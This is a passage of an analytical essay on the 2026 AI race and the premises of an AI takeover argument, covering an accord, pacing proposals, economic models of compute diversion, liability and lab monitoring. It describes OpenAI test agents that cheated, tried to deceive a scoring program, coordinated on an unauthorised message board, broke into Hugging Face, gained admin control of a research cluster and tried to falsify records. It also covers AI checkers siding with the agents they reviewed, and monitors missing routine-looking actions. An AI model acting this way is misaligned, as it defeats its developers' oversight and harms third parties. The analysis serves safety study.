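In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework themselves. A few days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His argument extends the prisoner's dilemma to countries and implies that a rule binding only American companies would not be enough.

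Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the call and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Fudenberg and Koh also list Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among Amodei's supporters.

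ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported a different view from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. He implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. If he is right that a company can delay a model it does not trust on its own, competition is a weaker reason to expect premise 2 to hold. However, a company loses much less by delaying one model than by slowing research for years, and it can keep using the delayed model internally.

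On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls on each company's models, an internal team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, although its text says laws might follow.

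In Gan's model, the accord would therefore leave the race as fast as before. Audits could still make the race safer, but companies would offset some of the benefit by speeding up. If every company raised the share of its compute that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The companies would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, because extra safety makes speed less dangerous. Gan's model does not cover how well the audits work, so an auditor who persuaded a company to withdraw a dangerous AI system could reduce the risk by more than these figures.

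Development has not visibly slowed since the accord, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. International work is still preparatory. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

### Whether competition is an excuse

A company that blames its rivals for its speed may want to go fast anyway. Even without rivals, it would have investors to satisfy, daily rent to pay on its chips and researchers who hope to make discoveries. Fudenberg and Koh note that some critics also suspect government intervention would mainly protect established companies. A shared limit on the speed of development could preserve the leaders' advantage, especially if it kept out newcomers.

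The companies' defenders can reply that a company looking for an excuse would not ask for rules that remove it. In the two-company example with D at 200, a company gets 10 if both race, 50 if a rule holds both to caution, and nothing if it slows down alone. A company in that position would race while asking for a binding rule. Bueno de Mesquita similarly argues in the UChicago Harris article that firms may support common rules out of self-interest, because the rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

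This reply shows that the companies' behaviour is consistent, but not that they are sincere. A company gives up almost nothing by asking for a rule that the government is unlikely to make, and by September the Treasury Secretary had publicly ruled out a pause. Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence. Letting outside evaluators work inside the company is a modest example. Slowing down without a rule is another, and Altman said that the July break-ins had forced OpenAI to pause some of its training. That pause counts against the idea that OpenAI only wants speed, but it is also evidence that a company can stop alone, at least for a short time.

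A misaligned model would receive the same copies and compute whether its developer felt forced to hurry or wanted to, but the motive matters when choosing a remedy. A company that races only because others do would have reason to follow a rule if it could see its rivals following it too. If the company wants speed for its own sake, it would look for ways around the rule, so regulators would have to measure its research compute themselves.

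## When supplied copies and compute count as reinforcements

Competition may lead a developer to run thousands of copies of a model it does not trust. If those copies only do their assigned work, they strengthen the developer rather than the model. According to premise 3 of the takeover argument, the copies would also serve the model's own aims, which would make them *reinforcements* for it.

### Four conditions

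For a group of copies to count as reinforcements, four things have to be true:

- The copies share an aim that their developer did not intend.
- They can coordinate, so that what one copy does helps the others.
- They can turn their compute, tools or permissions to that aim. This usually involves *diversion*, an agent's use of compute it was given for one task on another that the owner did not authorise.
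- They keep serving the aim after people notice.

Sabotage could be over before anyone noticed, so the last condition matters mainly for a takeover, which has to survive the developer's attempts to stop it.

Each condition can greatly reduce how many copies count as reinforcements. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 copies of a misaligned model. If a tenth of them can reach one another, 60% of those join a common effort, and each that joins can spare half its compute, the model has the equivalent of 900 copies working for it, or none if the developer then notices and stops them all.

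The table applies the conditions to four kinds of work, assuming that the model is misaligned.

| | Shared aim | Coordination | Usable resources | Continues once noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies on separate tasks, with no contact | Possible | No, except by acting alike | Only what each copy has | Unlikely |
| A group that shares messages | Possible, and messages can spread it | Yes | Yes, pooled | Only if it can avoid a shutdown |
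| A model that helps train its successor | Only if the aim carries over | One way, from old to new | Yes, part of a training run | Yes, in the successor |
| Copies that check other copies | Possible | Yes, through the work they review | Yes, their verdicts | They can delay the noticing |

### Copies with no contact

Suppose 30,000 copies, about as many as Anthropic had running at once in August 2026, work on separate tasks and can't contact each other. A copy debugging a training script could waste some compute or leave a flaw in the script, but it couldn't build on the others' work. An engineer who caught it could stop it, and no other copy would have the information to take its place.

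The copies might still act alike, because the same model tends to make the same decision in the same situation. Many copies could leave similar flaws in their code, each expecting the others to do the same. But they would all have to guess correctly, and a flaw repeated across thousands of files would be easier to find.

Complete isolation is also hard to maintain, because agents that work on the same company's software read files that other agents have edited, and any of those files can contain a message.

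### The dispute over shared aims

Cotra treats the copies of Alex as one party because they share the same parameters and so start with the same unintended aim. But copies can have the same kind of aim without having a reason to help each other. If each copy aims for its own work to score well, two copies are like two candidates for one job. They would have a common aim if each sought the same outcome, such as preventing the developer from retraining the model, no matter which copy achieved it. Training that scores each attempt on its own task seems more likely to make each copy aim for its own score, though developers also train agents to work in teams.

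Behaviour also varies with context. A copy that has failed at a task for two days may act very differently from one that has just started, and a copy told to look for wrongdoing may object to something that another copy would do.

The similarity of copies can also work in the developer's favour. A conspiracy of 700 people is fragile because one informer can ruin it. If each member independently has a 1% chance of informing, the chance that nobody does is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand. Copies of one model are not independent. If the model is disposed to report such a plan, almost every copy will report it and the plan will fail immediately, but if it is disposed to keep quiet, there may be no informer among 700 copies or even 700,000. A developer whose training has gone badly can't count on a few honest copies to warn it.

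### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some began exchanging messages. A large group later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its three investigators, including Cotra, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, powered the rest.

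| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 | Agents set up the message board |
| 11 | The attack begins, and hundreds of agents join it |
| 12 | Many agents stop at once, including the main coordinators |
| 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
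| 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after the attack began, but it did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it to its own model. It also had earlier chances to notice the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's technical report describes agents leaving each other messages as early as May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents using an improvised message board, but advised that the test could continue.

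### What the agents wanted

The agents that used the board were mostly stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Many of these tasks unintentionally had no valid solution.

Most of the agents had already found the answers by cheating. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they got the answers, so they looked for a way to deceive it. They hoped to find clues about how the scoring worked in Hugging Face's systems.

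METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. For about 60%, the main motive was to understand the scoring program or get its code. For about 30%, it was to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts, the motive Fortune (2026) had emphasised in July. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, and the two motives often overlapped.

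The agents were wrong about the scoring. OpenAI's version did not check how they had found their answers, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

### How the agents worked together

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator.

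Some agents also tried to help the group by volunteering for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might teach the others something about the scoring. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes put considerable pressure on them.

METR thinks the group of agents achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. OpenAI reports that the agents pooled computing power from separate tests. Both findings support premise 3, because OpenAI had supplied the copies and their compute for unrelated individual tasks.

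The group was inefficient, though. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and one gave the rest about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to deceive the scoring program.

Shared parameters may explain some of the cooperation. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because the same or a similar model had written them while working on a similar task. But copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also cooperated with copies of the research model. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) reports that agents from several tests could use the board. These agents had different tasks but faced the same obstacle, so a discovery about the scoring could help them all. OpenAI also found that agents adopted goals from each other's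 messages.

Copies of the same model also did not always make the same choice. One agent proposed a risky experiment to learn about the scoring, but decided not to try it at the end of its own run because it might hurt its score. Another promised to take part in such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours until a third agent pressed it to do as it had promised.

### The agents that did not join

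Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board. METR studied only those that did, so its findings can't show whether the others would have joined if they had found it.

About 500 agents used the board but did not take part in the attack. Most of them were probably absent at the time rather than refusing to join. Of the 533 agents that were still active when the attack began and had been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined quickly. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another took part but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, a second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first dropped the idea.

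No agent warned a human, though METR's search found between three and six that considered it. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 0.25% chance of reporting, there would have been a 95% chance of at least one report. The lack of reports is consistent with the concern that copies of one model keep quiet together. But the agents were reading each other's messages, and some reasoned that there was nobody to tell, without trying to find a way. A developer could learn more by giving agents an obvious way to report and seeing how many used it.

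### How far the case supports the premise

For several days, hundreds of agents coordinated to pursue a shared, unintended aim and diverted OpenAI's compute to it. So the copies a developer supplies can become reinforcements for an aim it never wanted, even when it has tried to keep the copies apart.

But their aim was narrow. METR found that most of the board's activity before the attack was about ways to deceive the scoring program, and it reports no plan to gain lasting control of anything. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

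Agents with a narrow aim can still seek broad powers. These agents were trying to get a test score, but of the 100 whose motives METR classified, 66 showed a wider interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. OpenAI found that some had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were gathering access and information that might be useful to the group. People who argue that a misaligned AI could try to take over expect it to behave this way.

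The evidence on whether the agents would have continued after people noticed is mixed. When Hugging Face cut them off, some waited for access to return or only told the rest that it was gone. Others turned to OpenAI's own research systems and had gained administrator control of a research cluster by 19 July. OpenAI then began stopping the tests, and later deactivated and encrypted the research model. OpenAI deserves only part of the credit for ending the attack, because Hugging Face had already shut the agents out and most of them had stopped a week earlier, for reasons METR could not determine.

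The test was unusual because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, and many agents had impossible tasks and enough budget to keep trying for days. But OpenAI also found cheating in work unrelated to cybersecurity, including tasks with a spreadsheet and a protein database. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities and motives of AI agents, argues in Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* that this suggests the cheating has deeper causes. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

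### A model that helps train its successor

A misaligned model that helped to train its successor would not need thousands of copies of itself if it could influence that one training run. The run could use far more compute than the model could divert unnoticed.

A misaligned model would have difficulty passing its aim on to its successor. The successor has different parameters, which the old model could shape only through its own part of the work, such as writing code, choosing examples or scoring answers. Developers can't reliably give a model the aims they want, and a misaligned model might do no better. Its opportunities are also limited for now, since OpenAI's agents still failed at most attempts to launch training runs and people came up with most of the important ideas.

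If the old model succeeded, the result would be very hard to undo. The developer could stop every copy of the old model, but the new model would still have the aim and would receive copies and compute of its own.

Habits can also carry over through training, without any model planning it. When OpenAI rebuilt its systems on 6 July, it erased an earlier message board, but agents had created another by 8 July. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while agents were using the earlier board. Unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the training runs that contributed to this model, and OpenAI thinks the habit began as a side effect of teaching agents to work in teams. Training had also rewarded some forms of cheating.

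This transfer is weaker than the takeover argument needs, since only a tendency to seek help and cheat carried over. Still, it suggests that a developer who stops a group of agents should also check any models it has trained on their behaviour.

### Copies that check other copies

No staff could review everything that 30,000 agents do, so developers use AI to check their work. An AI checker may have little compute to divert, but people rely on its verdict, and it sees other copies' work as part of its job. If it shares their unintended aim, it can help them just by approving work it should reject.

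An honest checker can also fail. If it misses 10% of harmful actions, adding a second checker with the same miss rate but independent mistakes would reduce the share that gets through to 1%. If the second checker were a copy of the first, with the same instructions and blind spots, the share might stay close to 10%.

METR faced this problem in its own investigation. It had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, and gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. About a tenth of the 1,196 records in the main set came from copies of Sol.

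METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. A second copy of Sol then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change. METR found no sign that either copy was lying, but was not confident that it would have detected a lie.

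Yet these checkers also supplied much of the evidence against the agents, including evidence that the agents had tried to falsify records of their own actions. On that evidence, the checkers were unreliable and too charitable, but they did not act as reinforcements for the agents they reviewed. A developer could avoid some of the checkers' blind spots by using a different model, but that would not guarantee an independent judgement, since copies of two different models had worked together in the attack.

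## Why developers have their own reasons to keep control

The agents that attacked Hugging Face also harmed their developer, OpenAI. They used compute that OpenAI had supplied for other work, and OpenAI acknowledged that they compromised parts of its research systems. In late August, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was still pausing some model work and had delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra while it reconsidered its safety practices.

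Losses like these support the main objection to premise 4, the claim that developers would not restrain a misaligned model in time. Wanting to make money is enough reason for a developer to want control of its agents, even if it does not worry about AI takeover.

### What a developer loses

The developer pays for any compute an agent wastes. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so agents that diverted 1% of those resources would have cost the company about $90 million. The loss is larger when chips are scarce, because customers would have paid more for that compute than it cost the developer.

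Customers also want agents that do what they are told. A bank will not give an agent access to its accounts if the agent might use them for something other than its task, so better control lets a developer sell to cautious customers and charge them more. Catalini and colleagues expect the companies that can check and certify their agents' work to gain an advantage over those that only produce a lot of it. They also predict that companies will sell guaranteed results and pay when an agent gets something wrong, which would give those companies a direct reason to prevent mistakes.

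A developer's most valuable possession may be the file that holds its best model. If the model copied itself to outside machines, whoever controlled those machines could obtain the product. The developer would want to prevent this even if it were sure the model was harmless.

Harm to outsiders can cost the developer money through lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Suppose a serious incident would cost a company with $50 billion in annual revenue 5% of its sales for a year. Safeguards that cut the yearly chance of an incident from 20% to 5% would then save it an average of $375 million in sales a year. That would pay for a large security team, but it is less than 1% of revenue, so the company might not accept a long delay for the same benefit.

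### The claim that poorly controlled AI is bad business

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A review on the legal site Jotwell explains that "normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet, not unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that humans will stay in control mainly because of market forces: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense."

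They expect companies to hand over responsibility gradually. In their example, someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system would have to pass many such tests before anyone let it make decisions with serious consequences.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that a human should approve each action. They argue that this removes much of the benefit of automation, so the human either becomes a rubber stamp or the company loses to a less careful rival. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment fit the first half of that prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on cheaper methods, many of them from other kinds of engineering:

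- An agent gets only the access its task requires.
- An automatic circuit breaker stops the agent when it crosses a set limit.
- Engineers make actions reversible where they can.
- Simpler and more reliable AI systems supervise more capable ones.

They expect more and more human jobs to consist of this kind of control, much as factory work shifted from manual labour to supervising machines.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had a worse safety record and lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped to cause Waymo's success. But they compare only four companies, and the fourth, Tesla, had been aggressive without yet suffering clear consequences. They also seem to understate the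 role of regulation, which they describe as small. A big part of why Cruise fell behind was that regulators, not the market, took away its licence.

They acknowledge that markets have often failed to make companies careful. Garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines sacrificed safety to compete, because workers and customers suffered much of the harm and could not easily judge the danger. Social media may be a more recent case, since researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, whereas people know which company to blame when a car crashes.

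Research agents inside an AI company resemble both examples in some ways. The attack on Hugging Face was like a car crash in that the victim noticed within days and investigators could identify the culprit. If an agent left a subtle flaw in the code for training the next model, no customer would complain, and the damage might not appear for months. The developer would have a self-interested reason to look for such flaws, but would not get the feedback that made unsafe cars unprofitable.

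Narayanan and Kapoor make another exception for a company so powerful that a failure could "take down civilization with it". The company's later bankruptcy would be little comfort. They argue from this that no company should be allowed to become that powerful, but people who worry about takeover think the leading AI developers are already becoming so.

### Replies to the business argument

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply by the Substack writer oliviahelens, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether AI will have made the labour market unrecognisable by 2035. It objects to the word "normal" because AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. The business argument could still hold even if that is right, because a technology can transform human life and still lose money when nobody controls it.

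Catalini and colleagues point out that the first AI products to succeed were chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code. A person can check their output in seconds, so customers could reject bad work almost at once. The market's record of rewarding reliability comes largely from products like these, and it may not continue with agents whose mistakes take months to find. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to skip the checking, which may leave them with "counterfeit utility", output that scores well on whatever the company measures but isn't what it wanted.

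The two sides also disagree about deception. A misaligned model that behaved well in all the easier tests would pass through the gradual process that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They regard deception as an engineering problem and believe the people looking for it have advantages. Developers can examine a model's internals, use AI to help detect lies, and set up several defences. Cotra's story assumes that these methods fail. If they work, a developer's interest in reliable products would also protect the developer against a hostile model.

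### Pinter's model of diversion

The arguments so far assume that a company can control its agents if it wants to. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter considers what happens if it can't. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. In his basic model, a company gives computing capacity to an AI agent, which divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task. The company knows the agent's objective but can't control how the agent uses the capacity.

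The agent values both the company's profit and a score from the unauthorised task. It might get the score by passing a test without solving the problem the test was meant to measure. An honest attempt that fails, such as a repair that leaves the bug in place, does not count as diversion.

As the agent diverts more capacity, each further unit adds less to its score. It stops when the last unit is worth the same to it in either use:

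m(X) × Πa = ψ ÷ (b0 + b)

- Πa is the extra profit that one more unit of useful capacity would bring.
- X is the total capacity that agents at all companies divert.
- m(X) is the share of profits that companies expect to keep. It is below 1 when there is a risk of a common loss, an event that destroys part of everyone's income. More diversion makes such an event more likely.
- ψ (the Greek letter psi) is how strongly the agent values its score.
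- b0 determines how quickly the reward for further diversion fades. If it is small, the reward fades fast.
- b is the amount of capacity the agent diverts.

Suppose ψ is 10, b0 is 1, and the company has 10 units of capacity. The table shows how diversion changes with the other two numbers.

| Situation | Πa | m(X) | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of a common loss | 2 | 1 | 10 ÷ 2 − 1 = 4 |
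| Prices make useful work worth more | 2.5 | 1 | 10 ÷ 2.5 − 1 = 3 |
| A common loss becomes likely | 2.5 | 0.8 | 10 ÷ 2 − 1 = 4 |

The change from 4 to 3 illustrates what Pinter calls price discipline. Companies need people as well as AI to make their products. When agents across the economy divert a lot of capacity, companies have less useful AI for people to work with, so they try to hire fewer people and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI more profitable, which gives agents that value profit a reason to divert less. If useful work were worth 10 or more in this example, the agents would divert nothing, even though they still valued the score.

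The risk of a common loss weakens this restraint. In the last row, companies expect to keep only four-fifths of their profits, as they would with a 40% chance of losing half. Pinter assumes the loss does not reduce the agent's score, since an agent may get credit for passing a test today even if a disaster later ruins the company. Useful work therefore becomes less attractive than diversion. This effect would disappear if the loss reduced the score by the same proportion.

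Expectations about diversion can then become self-fulfilling. Suppose useful work stays worth 2.5, there is no common risk when every agent diverts 3 units, and the risk cuts expected profits by a fifth when every agent diverts 4. Each agent then diverts 3 if it expects the others to divert 3, and 4 if it expects them to divert 4. Either outcome can last with the same agents and companies.

Pinter's example has two stable outcomes, in which agents divert about 3% or 87% of capacity. A third outcome, at 35%, is unstable, so a small change in expectations would move agents away from it. But the example assumes that a common loss destroys 99% of income, and with milder losses there is usually only one outcome.

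### What the restraint depends on

Price discipline works only because the agent values the company's profit. An agent that cared only about its score would divert everything, regardless of wages. Pinter suggests that an agent might value revenue because it pays for the agent's compute. That motive is plausible even for a misaligned agent, but it makes low diversion less reassuring. Like Alex in Cotra's story, an agent could do useful work now because profits would bring it more chips and copies to use later. Pinter's agents do not plan ahead this way.

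His basic model also has many independent agents, each too small to affect wages or the chance of a common loss. In an extension, one controller directs the agents at many companies, which is closer to a world where thousands of copies of a single model cooperate. The controller has a new reason to divert, because large-scale diversion lowers the wages its companies pay, which makes up for some of the lost profit. But it also has a reason to hold back, because its diversion makes a common loss more likely for all its companies. Diversion can rise or fall, depending on which effect is stronger.

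### Too much capacity, or too little

Pinter then lets companies choose how much AI capacity to install. Each company knows that its agents will divert some of that capacity, but treats wages and the risk of a common loss as beyond its control. When all companies add capacity, they compete for workers and wages rise. Useful work then becomes less profitable, and agents divert more than any one company expected. The extra diversion also raises the common risk, an externality that falls mostly on other companies and their workers.

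Companies therefore install too much capacity. In Pinter's numerical example, they choose 1 unit, while people would be best off with about 0.86. Each company acts in its own interest and would object if its agents diverted more, but together the companies create more risk than they would accept if they decided as a group.

With two industries, the result can be the opposite. Suppose people use software together with devices, and agents help to make both. If device makers install more capacity, they produce more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. The higher price gives software agents more reason to do useful work. In Pinter's example, software agents divert about 61% of their capacity and device agents only 0.25%. An extra unit of device capacity lowers total diversion by 0.021 units, whereas an extra unit of software capacity raises it by 0.634. The market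 therefore installs too little device capacity.

A tax on AI capacity could help or hurt people, depending on which capacity is taxed. In the same example, people gain from a small tax on software capacity, lose from one on device capacity, and gain from an equal tax on both. Pinter repeated the calculation for 27 combinations of how strongly the two kinds of agent value their scores. More device capacity made people better off in 25 of them, and the equal tax did so in all 27. There is no case for more device capacity if customers can easily replace one product with the other. A government would need to know a lot about both industries before setting different rates.

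### Why more checking need not help

In the basic model, companies cannot influence their agents. Pinter also considers what happens if they can pay for checks that reduce ψ, such as hidden tests that make it harder to score well by cheating.

In the earlier example, a company has 10 units of capacity, useful work is worth 2.5, and agents divert 3 units. If checks reduce ψ from 10 to 8, diversion falls to 2.2. But when every company adds the same checks, they all get more useful work from AI and want to hire more people to work alongside it. This raises wages and makes useful work less profitable. If the value of useful work falls to 2.35, diversion rises to about 2.4.

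Each company has paid for checks that achieve less than it expected. Pinter finds that without any common risk, companies would spend slightly too much on checking, and people would be better off if all the companies cut back a little. With common risk, checks also make a disaster less likely, which may or may not be enough to justify more checking.

The result changes if companies pay for the checks by buying less capacity. Suppose each company installs 9.2 units instead of 10 and uses the savings to bring ψ down to 8. Its agents then divert 2.2 units and leave 7 for useful work, the same amount as before. Companies have no reason to hire more people, so wages stay the same and nothing offsets the fall in diversion. The risk of a common loss also falls.

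Pinter shows that if companies start from their most profitable mix of capacity and checking, a small shift from capacity to checking makes people better off whenever diversion adds to the common risk, provided the feedback from that risk is not too strong. A developer might therefore do more good by moving some of its chip budget into oversight than by adding oversight while still planning to buy ever more chips. But a single developer would bear the full cost of the change and share the benefit with everyone else, much as in the race between two companies. Companies would have to make the shift together to achieve the whole gain.

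### Estimates from AI models

To get roughly realistic numbers, Pinter asked four AI models, Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, about an imaginary economy of 10,000 software companies over one year. Each gave three assessments. He asked how much agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if they diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income would remain after such a loss.

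With the models' central answers, agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, and the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. With these answers, common risk raises diversion by at most about an eighth of a percentage point, and only one outcome is possible. The models' more pessimistic scenarios are very different, with the chance of a common loss at about 68% in one and 83% in another.

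These central estimates are weak evidence that developers have little to fear. Pinter says the low level of diversion is largely an input, since the models supplied most of it in their answers. The models also interpreted diversion differently. Some answers were about an agent that manipulates tests inside one company, while others were about actions that damage shared systems. A model that would divert a lot of capacity might also give a dishonest estimate, or be unable to predict its own behaviour well enough to give an accurate one. Pinter suggests measuring diversion directly and studying how it responds to prices and to the rules companies use to reward their agents.

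### Liability for harm to others

Self-interest protects outsiders only as far as the company has to pay for their losses. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive called for OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of compute to build cyber defences and to release details about the attack. OpenAI's revenue is $50 billion a year, so it takes in that much in less than a day. A bill of that size would give it a reason to fix a particular security flaw, but little reason to run fewer agents.

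Liability makes a company pay when a court finds it responsible for someone's losses. It works best when the victim can identify the company and prove what happened, and when the damage is small enough for the company to cover. Narayanan and Kapoor list liability among the remedies that ended earlier races in which companies neglected safety. Catalini and colleagues recommend it to stop careless companies from outcompeting careful ones.

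Limited liability, which caps shareholders' losses at the value of their shares, weakens this incentive for the largest harms. Once damages exceed what the company owns, the victims bear the rest. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $20 billion a year, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $1 billion. A safeguard that removed the danger for $5 billion a year would be worth buying for society as a whole, but it would cost shareholders five times what it saved them. The limit makes no difference for an accident on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI could pay in full.

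*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that general-purpose agents are likely to behave in unpredictable ways that are hard to control by contract. A business might refuse to deal with an agent that had broken an earlier agreement, but this requires reliable records, which agents might be able to erase or falsify. One alternative is licensing, which would require special training for agents that work in fields such as law, finance or critical infrastructure, though some agents might be too dangerous to license.

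### Fines and audits

A regulator can fine a company for breaking a safety rule before anyone has been hurt. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU to document them, wherever the companies are based. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

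For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. That is 15 times what Hugging Face's chief executive asked for, and enough to justify substantial spending on safety, but it is only about 0.1% of Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading. A company that expected to gain much more by reaching the market first might accept the risk of a fine.

The act also mainly covers models that companies put on the market, and it exempts research and testing before release. It is less clear how far the act applies to a developer's internal use of an unreleased model. An unreleased model powered most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and such models do much of the research that interests people who worry about takeover.

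Audits can find a problem that neither customers nor courts would see. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend auditing a system before a company starts using it and regularly afterwards. Illinois requires audits by law, while the White House accord relies on companies to accept an outside auditor voluntarily. Companies can drop a voluntary commitment when a rival gets close, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, but a legal duty is harder to drop. But an auditor who examines a company once a year could miss agents that misbehave for a week and stop, unless the company keeps complete records and lets the auditor read them.

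## Whether developers watch their agents and cut them back

Premise 4 of the takeover argument is that developers would fail either to notice a model's misbehaviour or to cut the model back in time. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how they monitor the agents they use internally, and both stopped some of their work over safety concerns.

### What Anthropic's monitors check

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their compute. Anthropic's own oversight figures are for August, when it had about 30,000 agents at work.

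The automated monitor that checks each action beforehand usually takes only seconds. Mint reports that Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion decisions in August and that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 that month. People could not have done this work, because at 20 seconds per approval, as in the earlier example, Anthropic would have needed about 35,000 full-time staff.

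Another automated system reads transcripts of the agents' work afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 of them for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000. If both figures are right, it reads 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and a person sees one in every 1 to 2 million. If each case took an hour, human review would occupy little more than one full-time employee.

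The low blocking rate could mean that agents rarely do anything harmful or that the monitor misses a lot of it. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, an automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the vendor had planted. If the internal monitor were equally good and every block were justified, about 2,600 harmful actions would have got past it in August. Most would probably have been ordinary mistakes. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a misaligned model that knew about the monitor would choose actions that looked routine, which are probably harder to catch.

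The review of transcripts partly addresses this, because Anthropic designed it to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved this way for days. Whether Anthropic's system would have caught them depends on how well it connects different agents' records, which isn't clear from the published totals.

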